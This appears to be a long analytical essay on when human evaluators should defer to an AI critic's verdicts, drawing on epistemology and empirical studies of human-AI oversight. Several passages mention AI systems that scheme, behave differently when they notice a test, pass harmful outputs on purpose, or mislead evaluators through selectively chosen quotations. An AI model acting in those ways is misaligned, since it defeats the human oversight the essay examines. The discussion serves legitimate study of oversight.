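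Greenblatt also recommends deferring to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the job requires. He expects weaker systems to be less likely to scheme, easier to oversee and easier to recover from if they turn out to be untrustworthy. This advice can conflict with always following the more accurate source, because a more capable critic will usually have the better track record. If Greenblatt is right, that record is also more likely to be misleading.

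Greenblatt concedes much of the objection that nobody can verify these conditions. He mostly assumes that other work has already ruled out scheming, and he also assumes that AIs don't behave differently because they notice a test. The results on evaluation awareness suggest that the second assumption is hard to meet. Even under both assumptions, he expects behavioural tests to be useful for improving AIs but not to give a high level of assurance. The tests would have to show that good behaviour carries over to tasks that nobody could have checked, on a much larger scale than the tests. Some of the actions that matter most are also too risky to try out, and nobody knows what level of alignment is enough.

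### Refusing to defer also has costs

An evaluator who rejects the critic's verdict usually relies on their own judgment instead. The track record of that judgment also comes from cases that somebody could check. If the evaluator is right 70% of the time on ordinary outputs, there is no reason to think they do as well on outputs that no expert can check.

Greenblatt makes the same point about strategy. He argues that deep disagreement among AI safety researchers doesn't favour them over AIs, because they would face the same disagreements if they did the work themselves. He is answering the common objection that such disagreement shows it must be very hard to get an AI's judgment right. He also thinks that refusing to defer will become less and less practical as AIs improve, because human work will be too slow. If developers are in a great hurry, he thinks full deference to AIs that are barely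 capable enough is probably the best option, though he says it would be hugely risky and would much prefer more time.

For a single label, whether to defer to the critic depends on how likely its track record is to be misleading. Suppose that on outputs that can't be checked, the evaluator is right 60% of the time. The critic is right 85% of the time if its record carries over to these outputs, but only 20% if it has a problem the record didn't reveal. Following the critic then gives more accurate labels unless the chance of a hidden problem is above 38%, and few evaluators would estimate it that high.

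Whether to defer also depends on how much harm each error does. An evaluator's mistakes are scattered, while a critic with bad aims might reliably pass the most harmful outputs. If each of that critic's errors does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the evaluator should stop following the critic once the chance that it has bad aims passes about 3%. A clean record on checkable cases can't show whether that chance is 1% or 10%, so the evaluator needs other evidence, such as how the developer trained the critic and what researchers can learn from its internal workings. The threshold may be higher if the alternative is an exhausted rater who approves whatever looks tidy.

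### When the question is what people value

When evaluators are asked what people want, it is less clear what it would mean for a critic to be more accurate than people. Sophie Bridgers, a lead researcher on the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, argued with three colleagues that people will have to stay involved in judging whether AI systems act on human values, partly because a human value is by definition one that some people hold. If no person would endorse an AI's action even under the best conditions, the action isn't in line with human values. They agree that people can describe their own values badly, especially when rushed. They suggest that trained people answer and debate a series of questions, and that an AI draft principles from their answers and debate. The people would then criticise the draft, and the AI would point out where their criticisms contradict one another.

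Charlie Steiner, an AI alignment researcher, accepts that people are the source of information about human values but rejects most of the argument that follows. He thinks people are too inconsistent for careful questioning to reach one accurate answer, since their conclusions depend on what they happen to have read and how someone frames the question. He would rather have an AI learn an account of human values that allows for the inconsistency. He also points out that a good enough AI could predict what a committee reviewing an AI's proposal would decide, because the committee is a physical system. If the prediction is accurate, the committee doesn't need to meet. He adds that a real meeting gives an AI more opportunity to manipulate the people in it.

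In a hypothetical case, a family shares an AI assistant to help care for a dying man. He asks it how long he has left, but his daughter has told it not to say. The developer needs a rule for such cases. An AI predicts that a panel of patients, relatives and nurses would vote nine to three for answering the man honestly, and the developer adopts that rule without convening a panel. If the panel had met, it would have voted exactly as predicted.

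On Steiner's view, nothing has gone wrong, and Bridgers and colleagues have little basis in their own definition for objecting. The definition requires that people hold the value, and here they do, or would after discussion. It makes people the standard for a correct answer without requiring anyone to ask them. Developers already rely on this distinction whenever they use a reward model to score answers that no evaluator will read.

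But the case assumes that the prediction is right, and the developer can't assume that. The developer can find out whether an AI predicts panels well only by convening some panels and comparing their views with its predictions. That yields another track record, and if the panels have all discussed familiar questions, it won't show how well the AI predicts their views on a new one. Steiner's argument supports holding far fewer meetings, but the developer would still have to hold some.

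The panel might also do more than supply information. A surgeon who correctly predicts that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask, because the patient's agreement gives the surgeon permission. When the patient is unconscious, the surgeon may act on the prediction, but only because asking is impossible. Something similar seems true of rules that govern how an AI treats the public. If nobody asked the three dissenters, they had no chance to persuade the other nine, and afterwards no one can say that they agreed to the rule. This matters little for a label on the tone of an email, but it does matter for the dying man's family, and a more accurate prediction wouldn't make up for not asking.

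### Taking a moral view on trust

A related question in philosophy, about moral testimony, is whether a person should accept a moral claim just because someone reliable makes it. Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) describes Eleanor, who enjoys meat but realises that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she accepts a trustworthy friend's word that eating meat is wrong. Hills allows that Eleanor may know this, but argues that she lacks moral understanding. She doesn't grasp why eating meat is wrong in a way that would let her explain the view and work out what to do in a similar case.

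An evaluator who marks an answer as morally acceptable because the critic did is in Eleanor's position. The label may well be right, but the evaluator could not say what would have made the answer unacceptable, so they would have trouble noticing if the critic's moral judgments started to go wrong.

David Enoch argues in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that someone who knows another person is more likely to be right, but follows their own judgment anyway, knowingly accepts a higher risk of wronging others. The argument is strong when an evaluator's label determines how a model treats the public, and the evaluator's wish to understand seems a poor excuse for a worse label. It doesn't show that evaluators can do without understanding, since a developer also needs people who can tell when the critic is no longer more accurate than they are.

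Enoch's argument also depends on knowing who is more likely to be right. In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), Sarah McGrath compares moral advisers with weather forecasters. Anyone can check a forecast by waiting a day, but there is no comparable way to check a moral verdict without relying on people's moral judgments. An evaluator who picks a moral critic because it usually agrees with them has learned mainly that it shares their opinions.

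A more modest kind of track record is still possible. A developer can compare a critic's verdicts with those people reach after they have had time, discussed the question and heard the other side. If the critic matched these considered verdicts more often than a hurried rater does, the rater would have a good reason to follow it. The developer could maintain this record only as long as people kept reaching considered verdicts of their own.

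## Following a verdict, weighing it, and checking its reasons

A critic reports a security bug in a function that looks up a customer's past orders. The evaluator had read the function and thought it was fine, but now records it as "flawed". The label does not show why the evaluator changed their mind.

The evaluator may have taken the critic's word without looking at the code again. They may have treated the verdict as strong evidence, weighed it against their own reading, and decided the critic was more likely to be right. Or the critic may have pointed to line 14, which pastes whatever the customer types into a database command, and the evaluator may have tested this by typing a database command into the search box and getting back someone else's orders.

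In the running example, the critic is right 90% of the time and the evaluator 70%. An evaluator who goes by the critic's record alone should think the label is 90% likely to be right. One who also counts their own contrary reading should put it at 79.4%. One who has seen a stranger's orders on the screen can be practically certain, and would be just as certain if the critic were usually wrong.

Suppose the developer announces that an update broke the critic last week, and that its verdicts since then have been no better than chance. The evaluator who weighed the verdict should return to the 30% chance of a flaw they estimated from their own reading. The evaluator who took the critic's word no longer has any reason for their label. The evaluator who checked line 14 themselves doesn't need to change anything. Before the announcement, all three labels had raised the agreement rate by the same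 amount.

If the critic had reported only "security bug", the evaluator could have trusted the verdict or weighed it, but could not have checked it without searching the whole function. Because the critic named line 14, the evaluator can check the verdict without that search, though an evaluator in a hurry can still take it on trust.

### Letting the verdict replace one's own reasons

Philosophers disagree about whether to trust the judgment of someone who knows better or to weigh it. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, argued that a legitimate political authority gives people reasons that replace their own. Linda Zagzebski extended this to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). On her view, the fact that an authority believes something "replaces my other reasons" for believing or doubting it. This reason doesn't depend on what the authority believes, so if the critic had passed the function,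 the evaluator would have had just as good a reason to pass it. Jäger's (2022) survey, also titled *Epistemic Authority*, explains that on Zagzebski's view people may keep their own reasons in mind but should stop basing the belief on them.

The main argument for replacement is Raz's argument from track records. If the authority makes fewer mistakes than I do and I always adopt its view, I make as few mistakes as it does. If I let my own judgment back in, my error rate rises. Suppose the evaluator follows the critic in 79.4% of disagreements, the share in which the critic is right, and their own view in the rest. If they can't tell which disagreements to pick, they will be right 85.9% of the time overall, about four points worse than if they had always followed the critic.

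Weighing a verdict properly is also hard. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, points out that a strict Bayesian needs a prior opinion about every claim an expert might make and about how likely the expert was to make it. Few evaluators have any opinion about how often such a critic would flag such a line. Roussos defends simple deference as a reasonable substitute, because people can usually expect to do better by adopting an expert's probability than by keeping their own.

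But Raz's argument is strongest for an evaluator who has only a bare verdict to contribute. The evaluator who was sure about one output in five gained 1.2 points by overriding the critic when sure, and would lose that gain by replacing their own reasons with the critic's verdict. They would also lose the evidence that agreement provides, because they would be 90% sure of a label whether or not they had independently reached the same one.

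Jäger reports that Katherine Dormandy makes the same point in general terms, arguing that two independent reasons support a belief better than one. Defenders of replacement answer that the authority has usually considered the layperson's reasons already, so adding them would count them twice. That is a fair warning, but it justifies dropping one's own reasons altogether only if the authority has considered all of them.

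### Reasons the authority may have missed

Jäger retells a story from the logician Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot had to plan a long flight. After careful calculation he chose a route that crossed a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, gave no reason and took off. Bocheński followed, but he could not tell whether the instructor had considered his reasons and rejected them or had never thought of them. An evaluator who reads only "security bug" likewise cannot tell whether the AI critic's verdict takes account of the evaluator's own reasons.

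Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann, who defend replacement, reply with the example of an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye. If a layperson looks up on a clear night and sees nothing, they may take that into account, because the astronomer no longer has special authority on the question. Jäger objects that, by the same reasoning, the astronomer would also lose authority if the layperson did see the comet, and it would be odd to lose authority by being right. The dispute hardly matters for an evaluator who can run the function, since both sides let them use the result.

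An authority can also say something absurd. Zagzebski's example is a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. Grundmann argues in *Preemptive Authority* that replacement still lets laypeople reject some outrageous judgments but not all, and that some outrageous judgments are true. According to Jäger, Grundmann allows laypeople to reject a judgment when other authorities disagree, the reasoning contains a logical mistake, or the claim conflicts with what another discipline has established. An evaluator needs no knowledge of security to reject a report of a bug on line 40 of a thirty-line function, but would need some to reject a report of a nonexistent bug on line 14.

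Replacement also has a drawback when the evaluator's own reasons are good. Suppose they had found the problem in line 14 before the critic's report arrived. Under Zagzebski's principle, they would base the label on the critic's word instead. If they then learned of the broken update, they would have no support left for something they could have proved. Arnon Keren defends replacement by arguing that trusting what someone tells you means lowering your guard, which a person who still relies on their own reasons hasn't done. Jäger answers that trust comes in degrees, and that Keren hasn't shown when it is rational to lower one's guard completely. An evaluator has a further reason to stay on guard, since the developer is paying them to do so.

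Jäger also points out that good teachers want pupils to see where they went wrong rather than swap their own reasons for the teacher's conclusion. A critic that points to line 14 can help in this way, because an evaluator who has seen how that bug works may spot the next one alone. Reading only "security bug" would give them nothing they could use on another function.

### Lange's account of deference to AI

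*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies this debate to AI systems that outperform human experts. The track-record argument looks especially strong for these systems, because they can have very good records and don't get tired. But Lange thinks that AI also strengthens the objections. Users impressed by an AI's success may assume that it has already considered whatever they know. An AI's mistakes are harder to notice because it shows no hesitation and no reasoning that a user could inspect, so people can keep trusting a bad authority for longer. And if the AI gives only an answer, users who set aside their own reasons get no others to replace them.

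These objections are strongest against a bare verdict. A critic that names line 14 gives the evaluator a reason, and some AI systems report a confidence that matches their accuracy fairly well, better than many human experts do. *Experts or Authorities?* (2023) raises the more basic objection that an accurate AI isn't an expert, because expertise requires understanding. Even if that is right, a record of 90% accuracy is still evidence that an evaluator would be unwise to ignore.

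Lange's alternative is a total-evidence view, on which the AI's output is one reason among others. He turns it into a rule. The user should withhold or reconsider deference in any of these cases:

- The question lies outside the area in which the AI has a validated record.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

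Otherwise the user should defer.

The rule usually produces the same label as replacement. An evaluator who only had an impression that the function was fine meets none of the four conditions, so they should record "flawed". Unlike replacement, the rule also tells the evaluator what to watch for. The last condition is hard to apply to a bare verdict, because the evaluator would have to know what the critic had considered. If the critic's report discusses line 14 and nothing outside the function, the evaluator can see that the critic may not have known about a filter elsewhere in the program that removes dangerous input.

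Lange claims that this view justifies human oversight on grounds of accuracy alone, explains why distrust of an unproven AI can be rational, and protects people's skills, because experts must stay engaged to notice the exceptions. The last claim is the weakest, because the rule requires people to be able to notice exceptions but doesn't give them that ability, and someone who follows a good critic may go weeks without meeting an exception. In the abstract of a 2026 article on therapy chatbots, listed by MCML, a machine-learning centre in Munich, Lange leaves open whether well-judged deference lasts. Users who come to see a chatbot as a person may drift towards trusting it more than its record justifies.

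### Better information or better judgment

An adviser can be more reliable than we are because she knows more or because she reasons better about what we both know. Elga (2006) illustrates the difference in *Reflection and Disagreement* with a weather forecaster. Normally the forecaster has more information than we do and interprets it better, so if she puts the chance of rain at 60%, so should we. If she is drunk, she still has the information, but we shouldn't rely on her judgment. If we have secretly been seeding the clouds to make it rain, her judgment may be excellent, but she is missing an important fact.

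Elga calls an adviser whom we follow on both counts an expert. If $P$ is our probability for a claim $H$ and $P'$ is the adviser's, then

$$P(H \mid \text{adviser has } P') = P'(H)$$

When we trust the adviser's judgment but know something, $X$, that she doesn't, Elga says we should treat her as a guru:

$$P(H \mid \text{adviser has } P') = P'(H \mid X)$$

So we should believe what she would believe if we told her about the clouds. Elga compares this to Ned Hall's 1994 proposal to change a principle about how known chances should guide a person's confidence.

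Suppose the critic assumes that only the company's own staff can use the order function, and puts the chance of an exploitable bug at 5%. The evaluator knows that customers will be able to type into it from next week, and the critic would put the chance at 80% for a function open to the public. If the evaluator trusts the critic's judgment about code, they should say 80%. Adopting the 5%, or averaging it with their own guess, would ignore what they know. With an AI critic, they can add the missing fact and ask again instead of imagining the better-informed answer, as Lange also suggests.

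When the adviser has good information but poor judgment, the evaluator should use the information and draw their own conclusion. For example, someone can ask a drunk forecaster for the pressure readings and ignore the forecast. *Facing AI*, a conference abstract, attributes both better information and better judgment to AI systems, but an AI may have only one of these advantages on a particular set of questions. Elga adds that it is rarely reasonable in practice to follow an adviser whatever she says, because she might say something absurd, such as that it will rain eggplants.

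### What happened when raters saw only the evidence

The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues separated an AI's information from its judgment. Their AI split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained how they related to each claim, and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, threw out badly formatted runs, and took the majority verdict. They measured the AI's confidence as the share of the remaining runs that agreed with the majority, and it tracked accuracy fairly well.

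Jain and colleagues recruited 475 people through Prolific, a website for paid research tasks, to rate all 1,918 sentences without help. The majority vote of about five raters per sentence was right 80.6% of the time (an appendix gives 84.7%), both below the AI's 87.7%. They then kept the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 0.62 and used the human majority for the other 280 sentences. This raised accuracy to 89.3%, because the human majority was more accurate than the AI on those sentences. They chose the cut-off using the same sentences they reported results on, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new ones.

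They then tested whether the AI could still help people on the sentences where it was less accurate than they were. Ten separate groups of about 72 people each rated sentences on which the AI had low confidence. One group worked alone, and each of the others saw a different selection from the AI's output. The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences for three of the groups.

| What raters saw | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong | All 280 sentences |
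|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% (calculated from the other two columns) | 69.8% |

Raters who saw only search results and quotations did better than people working alone when the AI was right, and no worse when it was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did better still when it was right, but far worse than people working alone when it was wrong. They had the same kind of evidence as the first group and could have used it to catch the AI's mistakes, but seeing its conclusions seems to have stopped many of them from doing so.

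Other displays fit this pattern less well. Showing the verdict with a confidence score but no evidence also made raters significantly worse when the AI was wrong. Showing the verdict alone lowered their accuracy by an amount that could have been due to chance. Another group saw two AI arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". This caused no over-reliance but didn't help either, possibly because the display had twice as much text as the next longest one.

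The problem persisted even though every display warned raters that it could be misleading. In a follow-up, Jain and colleagues offered a bonus worth an hour's pay for 80% accuracy, but raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. Every kind of help also made raters slower, and search results and quotations were among the slowest.

The evidence-only result is less secure than the result on over-reliance. The improvement from 67.3% to 73.3% had a p-value of 0.023, but nine displays were compared with the unaided group, and the chance that at least one would differ this much by luck alone is roughly one in five. The drop in accuracy among raters who saw reasoning and verdicts was much less likely to be luck (p < 0.001).

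Practice may also have improved the study's best overall figure, as the researchers acknowledge. Jain and colleagues reran the evidence-only version with more ratings per sentence and used the majority vote on the 280 sentences. They reached 91.3% on the full set, compared with 89.3% when unaided people rated those sentences in the first round. People from earlier rounds could take part in the rerun.

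A third round, with practised raters in every group, gave a fairer comparison. Individual raters working alone now scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. When people rated only the low-confidence sentences, overall accuracy was almost the same without help (90.3%) as with evidence (90.5%). The fullest display, which showed evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. A display that helps novices may therefore need to be changed or removed once they have learned the task.

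### Flaws that stay hard to check

These experiments support showing evaluators material they can check instead of conclusions they can only accept. In Elga's terms, the AI had useful information about the 280 sentences but poor judgment, and people did best when given only the information. A program also confirmed that each quotation came from a search result, so raters could rely on its wording when deciding whether the quotation settled the question.

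However, the AI in this study was not trying to mislead anyone. A critic could mislead an evaluator without stating a verdict by quoting only passages that favoured a wrong answer. The task also suited human checking, since one or two quotations can often settle whether a sentence is accurate.

Some flaws remain hard to verify after the critic has pointed to them. Suppose the critic reports that a line comparing passwords takes a few billionths of a second longer when more of the opening characters are correct, which would let an attacker with a precise clock guess the password one character at a time. Such leaks exist, but the line looks like an ordinary comparison, and confirming the leak takes thousands of careful measurements. The critic's explanation may convince the evaluator, but an equally fluent account of a nonexistent leak might have too. With line 14, by contrast, the evaluator's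 test would have exposed the critic's mistake if there had been one.

Insisting on confirmation can also make the labels worse. Out of 1,000 outputs in the running example, the critic flags 500, of which 450 are flawed and 50 are fine. Suppose the evaluator drops every flag they can't confirm. If they fail to confirm more than 50 of the real flaws, or one in nine, they introduce more errors than they remove, even if they catch all 50 false alarms. The labels are then worse than if they had accepted every flag. An evaluator might confirm nearly every bug like the one in line 14, but would probably fail to confirm most timing leaks. For a timing leak, they can therefore only trust the verdict or weigh it, as if the critic had reported only "security bug". They can still record that nobody has confirmed the flaw, so that someone with the right equipment knows to test it.

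## What the human adds when human and critic disagree

When a critic reports a timing leak that the evaluator can't confirm, the evaluator still has to record a label. If they record "flawed", the developer gets the same label the critic would have given alone. The evaluator can change the label only by overriding the critic, which improves accuracy only if the critic was wrong. Their marginal contribution is therefore the accuracy of the final labels minus the deference baseline, which is the accuracy of adopting the critic's verdict every time. With two possible labels, that contribution equals the share of outputs on which the evaluator overrides a wrong verdict minus the share on which they override a right one.

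### Opportunity, risk and the ceiling

The size of this contribution depends on how often each party is right when the other is wrong. Shi and colleagues define two shares. Let $A = 1$ if the AI's verdict on an output is right and $A = 0$ if it is wrong, and let $H$ do the same for the person's own verdict. The correction opportunity $\Omega$ and the correction risk $R$ are

$$\Omega = \Pr(H=1, A=0), \qquad R = \Pr(H=0, A=1)$$

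If the human's verdict always overrode the critic's, it would correct the critic on a share $\Omega$ of outputs (the opportunity) and replace a right answer with a wrong one on a share $R$ (the risk). In the running example, the human is right 70% of the time, the critic is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, so $\Omega$ = 0.7 × 0.1 = 7% and $R$ = 0.3 × 0.9 = 27%.

A perfect selector would know who was right in every disagreement. No way of choosing between the two verdicts can do better than its accuracy, which is the ceiling:

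$$\Pr(A=1) + \Omega = 90\% + 7\% = 97\%$$

Both verdicts are wrong on the remaining 3% of outputs. The perfect selector beats the better of the two judges by the smaller of the opportunity and the risk, which is 7 points here. The evaluator who overrode the critic only when sure gained 1.2 of those points.

The person's accuracy on the AI's errors is

$$\Pr(H=1 \mid A=0) = \frac{\Omega}{\Pr(A=0)}$$

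The evaluator's own verdicts are correct in 70% of the cases the critic gets wrong (7% divided by 10%). If the evaluator defers whenever they are unsure, the labels they record are correct in 19.2% of those cases (192 of the critic's 1,000 errors), and if they always defer, in none. Yet these two sets of labels are 91.2% and 90% accurate overall, compared with 70% for the evaluator alone. Deferring can therefore raise overall accuracy while making people much less likely to correct the critic's errors, the only cases in which they could improve on it.

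The opportunity also shrinks if the human's and the critic's errors overlap more, even if each is as accurate as before. If both are wrong about 60 outputs in 1,000 instead of 30, the opportunity falls from 7% to 4% and the ceiling from 97% to 94%.

### When a pair beats both of its members

The rule about overrides that Campagner and colleagues derived for a more accurate AI is part of a more general theorem. It covers any person and AI who choose between two answers, provided that any answer they agree on is final. The pair is more accurate than either one alone if and only if the person is right in more than half of the disagreements where the final answer follows the person, and the AI is right in more than half of those where the final answer follows the AI.

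The proof takes little more than subtraction. The final answer $F$ differs from the AI's only where the person overrides it, so

$$\Pr(F \text{ right}) - \Pr(A \text{ right}) = \Pr(\text{right override}) - \Pr(\text{wrong override})$$

A person working with an AI is more accurate than the AI alone only if the person's right overrides outnumber the wrong ones, and more accurate than the person alone only if right switches to the AI's answer outnumber wrong ones. In all seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues examined, clinicians who switched to the AI's answer were usually right to do so.

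A person doesn't have to be good at the task overall to meet these conditions. An evaluator who overrides the critic on only five outputs in 10,000, and is right about three of them, has beaten it. People can also still beat the critic if they sometimes abandon an answer they share with it. Clinicians reading spinal X-rays abandoned a shared answer 26 times, and it had been right 16 of those times. They still beat both the AI and their own unaided performance by at least nine points, because they were right in 45 of 54 overrides and 38 of 43 switches.

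The theorem describes success but gives evaluators no way to achieve it, since nobody knows at the time who is right. Even perfectly calibrated confidence is not enough to guide them. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that any fixed rule for turning the two parties' stated probabilities into a verdict does worse than the less accurate party in some situation, unless the rule in effect always follows the same party.

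Suppose an evaluator is 96% sure that each of 100 outputs is flawed, and 96 of them are, so the evaluator's confidence is perfectly calibrated. The critic flags those 96 and approves the other four, with 90% confidence. The two disagree only on those four, and the critic is right about all of them. A rule that follows the more confident party would side with the evaluator and be wrong on all four. The evaluator's 96% is accurate as an average over all 100 outputs, but not for the four on which the critic disagrees.

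The confident evaluator in the running example gained 1.2 points because their errors were independent of the critic's. Real evaluators can't assume independence, so they or the developer need records of who turned out to be right in past disagreements. The proof leaves one exception, a party who is certain, because if that certainty is calibrated, nothing the other party believes could change it. Peng and colleagues suggest putting one party in charge and having the other override only obvious errors. An evaluator who has typed a database command into the search box and got back a stranger's orders can be almost certain that there is a security flaw.

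### How often people are right where the AI is wrong

Shi and colleagues measured the opportunity for humans to improve on an AI critic's judgment in tasks that resemble real oversight, such as spotting deception, unsafe plans and biased answers. They assembled 3,957 items from eight datasets and collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters. For each item, they took the most common answer among three raters as the human verdict.

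Unaided raters were right on 62.5% of items, and Sonnet, one of Anthropic's Claude models, on 65.3%. The raters were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, while Sonnet was right and the raters wrong on 15.5%. Choosing the right answer whenever either the raters or Sonnet had it would therefore have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. With Google's Gemini in place of Sonnet, the raters were right and the model wrong on 13.2% of items, and choosing this way would have given 76.6% accuracy.

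The opportunity would have been higher, at about 21.7%, if the raters' errors had been independent of Sonnet's, so people and the model found many of the same items hard. The two models' errors overlapped even more. The error correlation (0 for unrelated errors, 1 for identical ones) was 0.41 between raters and a model, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. On the items held back for testing, the ceiling was 78.1% to 79.1% for a model paired with people and 74.9% for the two models paired with each other. Replacing the raters with a second AI would therefore have left fewer errors that the pair could correct, though this holds only for the two models that the study compared.

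These tasks overstate what people could add to a critic that is right 90% of the time. Shi and colleagues deliberately chose datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, and rejected several others because models had almost solved them. People can improve on the AI only where it is wrong, so a critic that is right 95% of the time leaves them at most 5% of cases to correct.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found less to gain from human judgment on a broader mix of tasks that included science questions and long documents. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was right 68.9% of the time, against 49.9% for a majority vote of human raters. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items.

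### Help that leaves fewer errors corrected

Shi and colleagues also gave raters two kinds of AI help. In one, Sonnet offered three candidate answers with short reasons, in random order and without showing its confidence. In the other, Gemini filled in the parts of the task it was confident about. The changes are measured relative to unaided raters.

| Help | All items | Items the AI got wrong | Items the AI got right |
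|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet's three candidates | 62.5% to 61.7% | 36.7% to 20.6% | up 7.3 points |
| Gemini's subtasks | 62.5% to 64.5% | 36.2% to 21.8% | up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed, because raters adopted more of the AI's right answers and more of its wrong ones. But with Sonnet's help the opportunity fell from 12.7% to about 7.1%, and the best accuracy any selector could reach fell from 78.0% to about 72.4%. Even a developer who later found a perfect way to choose between rater and AI could not recover the lost corrections, because the raters no longer had the right answers in those cases.

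Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They ran each condition as a separate study, and it isn't clear from their records that raters were assigned at random. They also give an example of how easily such data can mislead. Some datasets included older data with extra unaided raters per question, and because larger panels vote more accurately, the unaided group looked better than it was until they removed the extra ratings. But accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong fell by 14 to 16 points, and it fell with both models and both kinds of help.

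The raters' choices partly explain this. On a dataset about lying, Sonnet's top candidate was sometimes wrong while another of its candidates was right. Of the raters who chose a listed candidate in those cases, only 11% chose the right one. They couldn't see which candidate was Sonnet's top one, so the wrong candidate or the reason given for it must have been persuasive in itself. Gemini's method was meant to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on cultural knowledge questions Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, and raters mostly reviewed its answers.

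The decline matters most where errors cause harm. In one dataset, raters judged whether detailed plans written by AI agents were unsafe. Unaided raters recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% for raters helped by Sonnet and 84.9% for raters helped by Gemini. The helped raters did better than the unaided ones on the safe plans, so help had made them more willing to approve.

Xu and colleagues had found a milder version of this pattern. On items where GPT-5-mini had low confidence, showing raters the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Raters gained 17.4 points when the model's answer was right and 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain could have been chance. Splitting tasks into parts helped with reading comprehension and fact-finding but not with deception. Xu and colleagues think the parts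 covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI was deceiving anyone.

### Choosing between the two answers by confidence

Instead of showing people the AI's answer, a developer can collect the human and AI answers separately and have a program choose between them, which is called routing. Jain and colleagues gained 1.6 points this way in their fact-checking study. Shi and colleagues tried it in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing of raters with a model. Even when they picked the routing rule that did best on the test items, which biases the result upward, the average was 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone. Xu and colleagues gained 0.4 of a possible 8.9 points.

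Routing fails when confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Shi and colleagues measured the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. Sonnet's stated confidence scored 0.73, Gemini's 0.68, and the level of agreement among the human raters 0.64. The evaluator in the running example, who is sure on a fifth of outputs, would score 0.62. So the 1.2-point gain came from assuming independent errors, not from the evaluator being unusually good at knowing when they are right.

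Rescaling the confidence scores to match observed accuracy did not reliably make them better at identifying errors. Shi and colleagues also had an AI read each question and decide who should answer it, based on the kinds of task on which people had beaten the model in Xu and colleagues' study. On average, this method scored about a point lower than always using the AI, a difference that could be due to chance. The human strengths found in one collection of tasks did not carry over to another.

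### A second person as tie-breaker

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a way of using disagreements that needs no confidence scores. A person and an AI judge a case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, that answer stands; otherwise, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. Berger and colleagues compared this with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice and then decides.

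The study used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and false headlines. The tie-breaker method was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall. People and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. When the AI was right in a disagreement, advised people adopted its answer 34% of the time, and tie-breakers sided with it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, advised people rejected its answer 80% of the time, and tie-breakers sided against it 47% of the time.

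The table applies these rates to 1,000 cases. In about 210 the AI disagrees with the first person and is right, and in about 130 it disagrees and is wrong.

| Who settles the disagreement | Right where the AI is right (of 210) | Right where the AI is wrong (of 130) | Total right (of 340) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the AI's advice | 71 | 104 | 175 |
| A second person, judging independently | 149 | 61 | 210 |
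| Nobody, so the AI's answer stands | 210 | 0 | 210 |

The rates are rounded averages across very different tasks, so the totals are approximate. The tie-breakers let through 69 of the AI's 130 errors, while the advised people let through only 26. The tie-breakers are still more accurate overall because they wrongly overrule the AI 61 times instead of 139. If accepting a wrong AI answer does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as overruling a right one, the less accurate protocol is better. On these averages, the tie-breakers are right no more often than a rule of always following the AI, which corrects none of the AI's errors.

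The advised people mostly kept their first answer whether the AI was right or wrong, so their 80% doesn't mean that they were good at spotting bad advice. In this they were rather like the radiologists in the study by Agarwal and colleagues who gave AI predictions too little weight. The advised people sided with the AI 14 points more often when it was right than when it was wrong. The tie-breakers' gap was only slightly better, at 18 points. The larger difference is that the tie-breakers sided with the AI far more often overall, and the AI was usually right.

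Berger and colleagues calculated the tie-breaker results by pairing unaided judgments that people had already made. A real tie-breaker would probably know that a colleague and an AI had just disagreed, and might take more care or lean towards whichever they trusted. The method also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and it depends on people who can do the task unaided. On fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right 51.1% of the time, the method did worse in three of the seven comparisons with people who saw some form of AI explanation.

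With the accuracies in the running example, using the tie-breaker would make the labels 86.8% accurate, compared with 90% for always deferring to the critic. The final label differs from the critic's only if both evaluators disagree with the critic. Out of 1,000 outputs, both evaluators are right and the critic is wrong on 49 (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.1), and both are wrong and the critic is right on 81 (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.9). Two evaluators who are each right 70% of the time improve on a critic only if it is right less than about 84.5% of the time.

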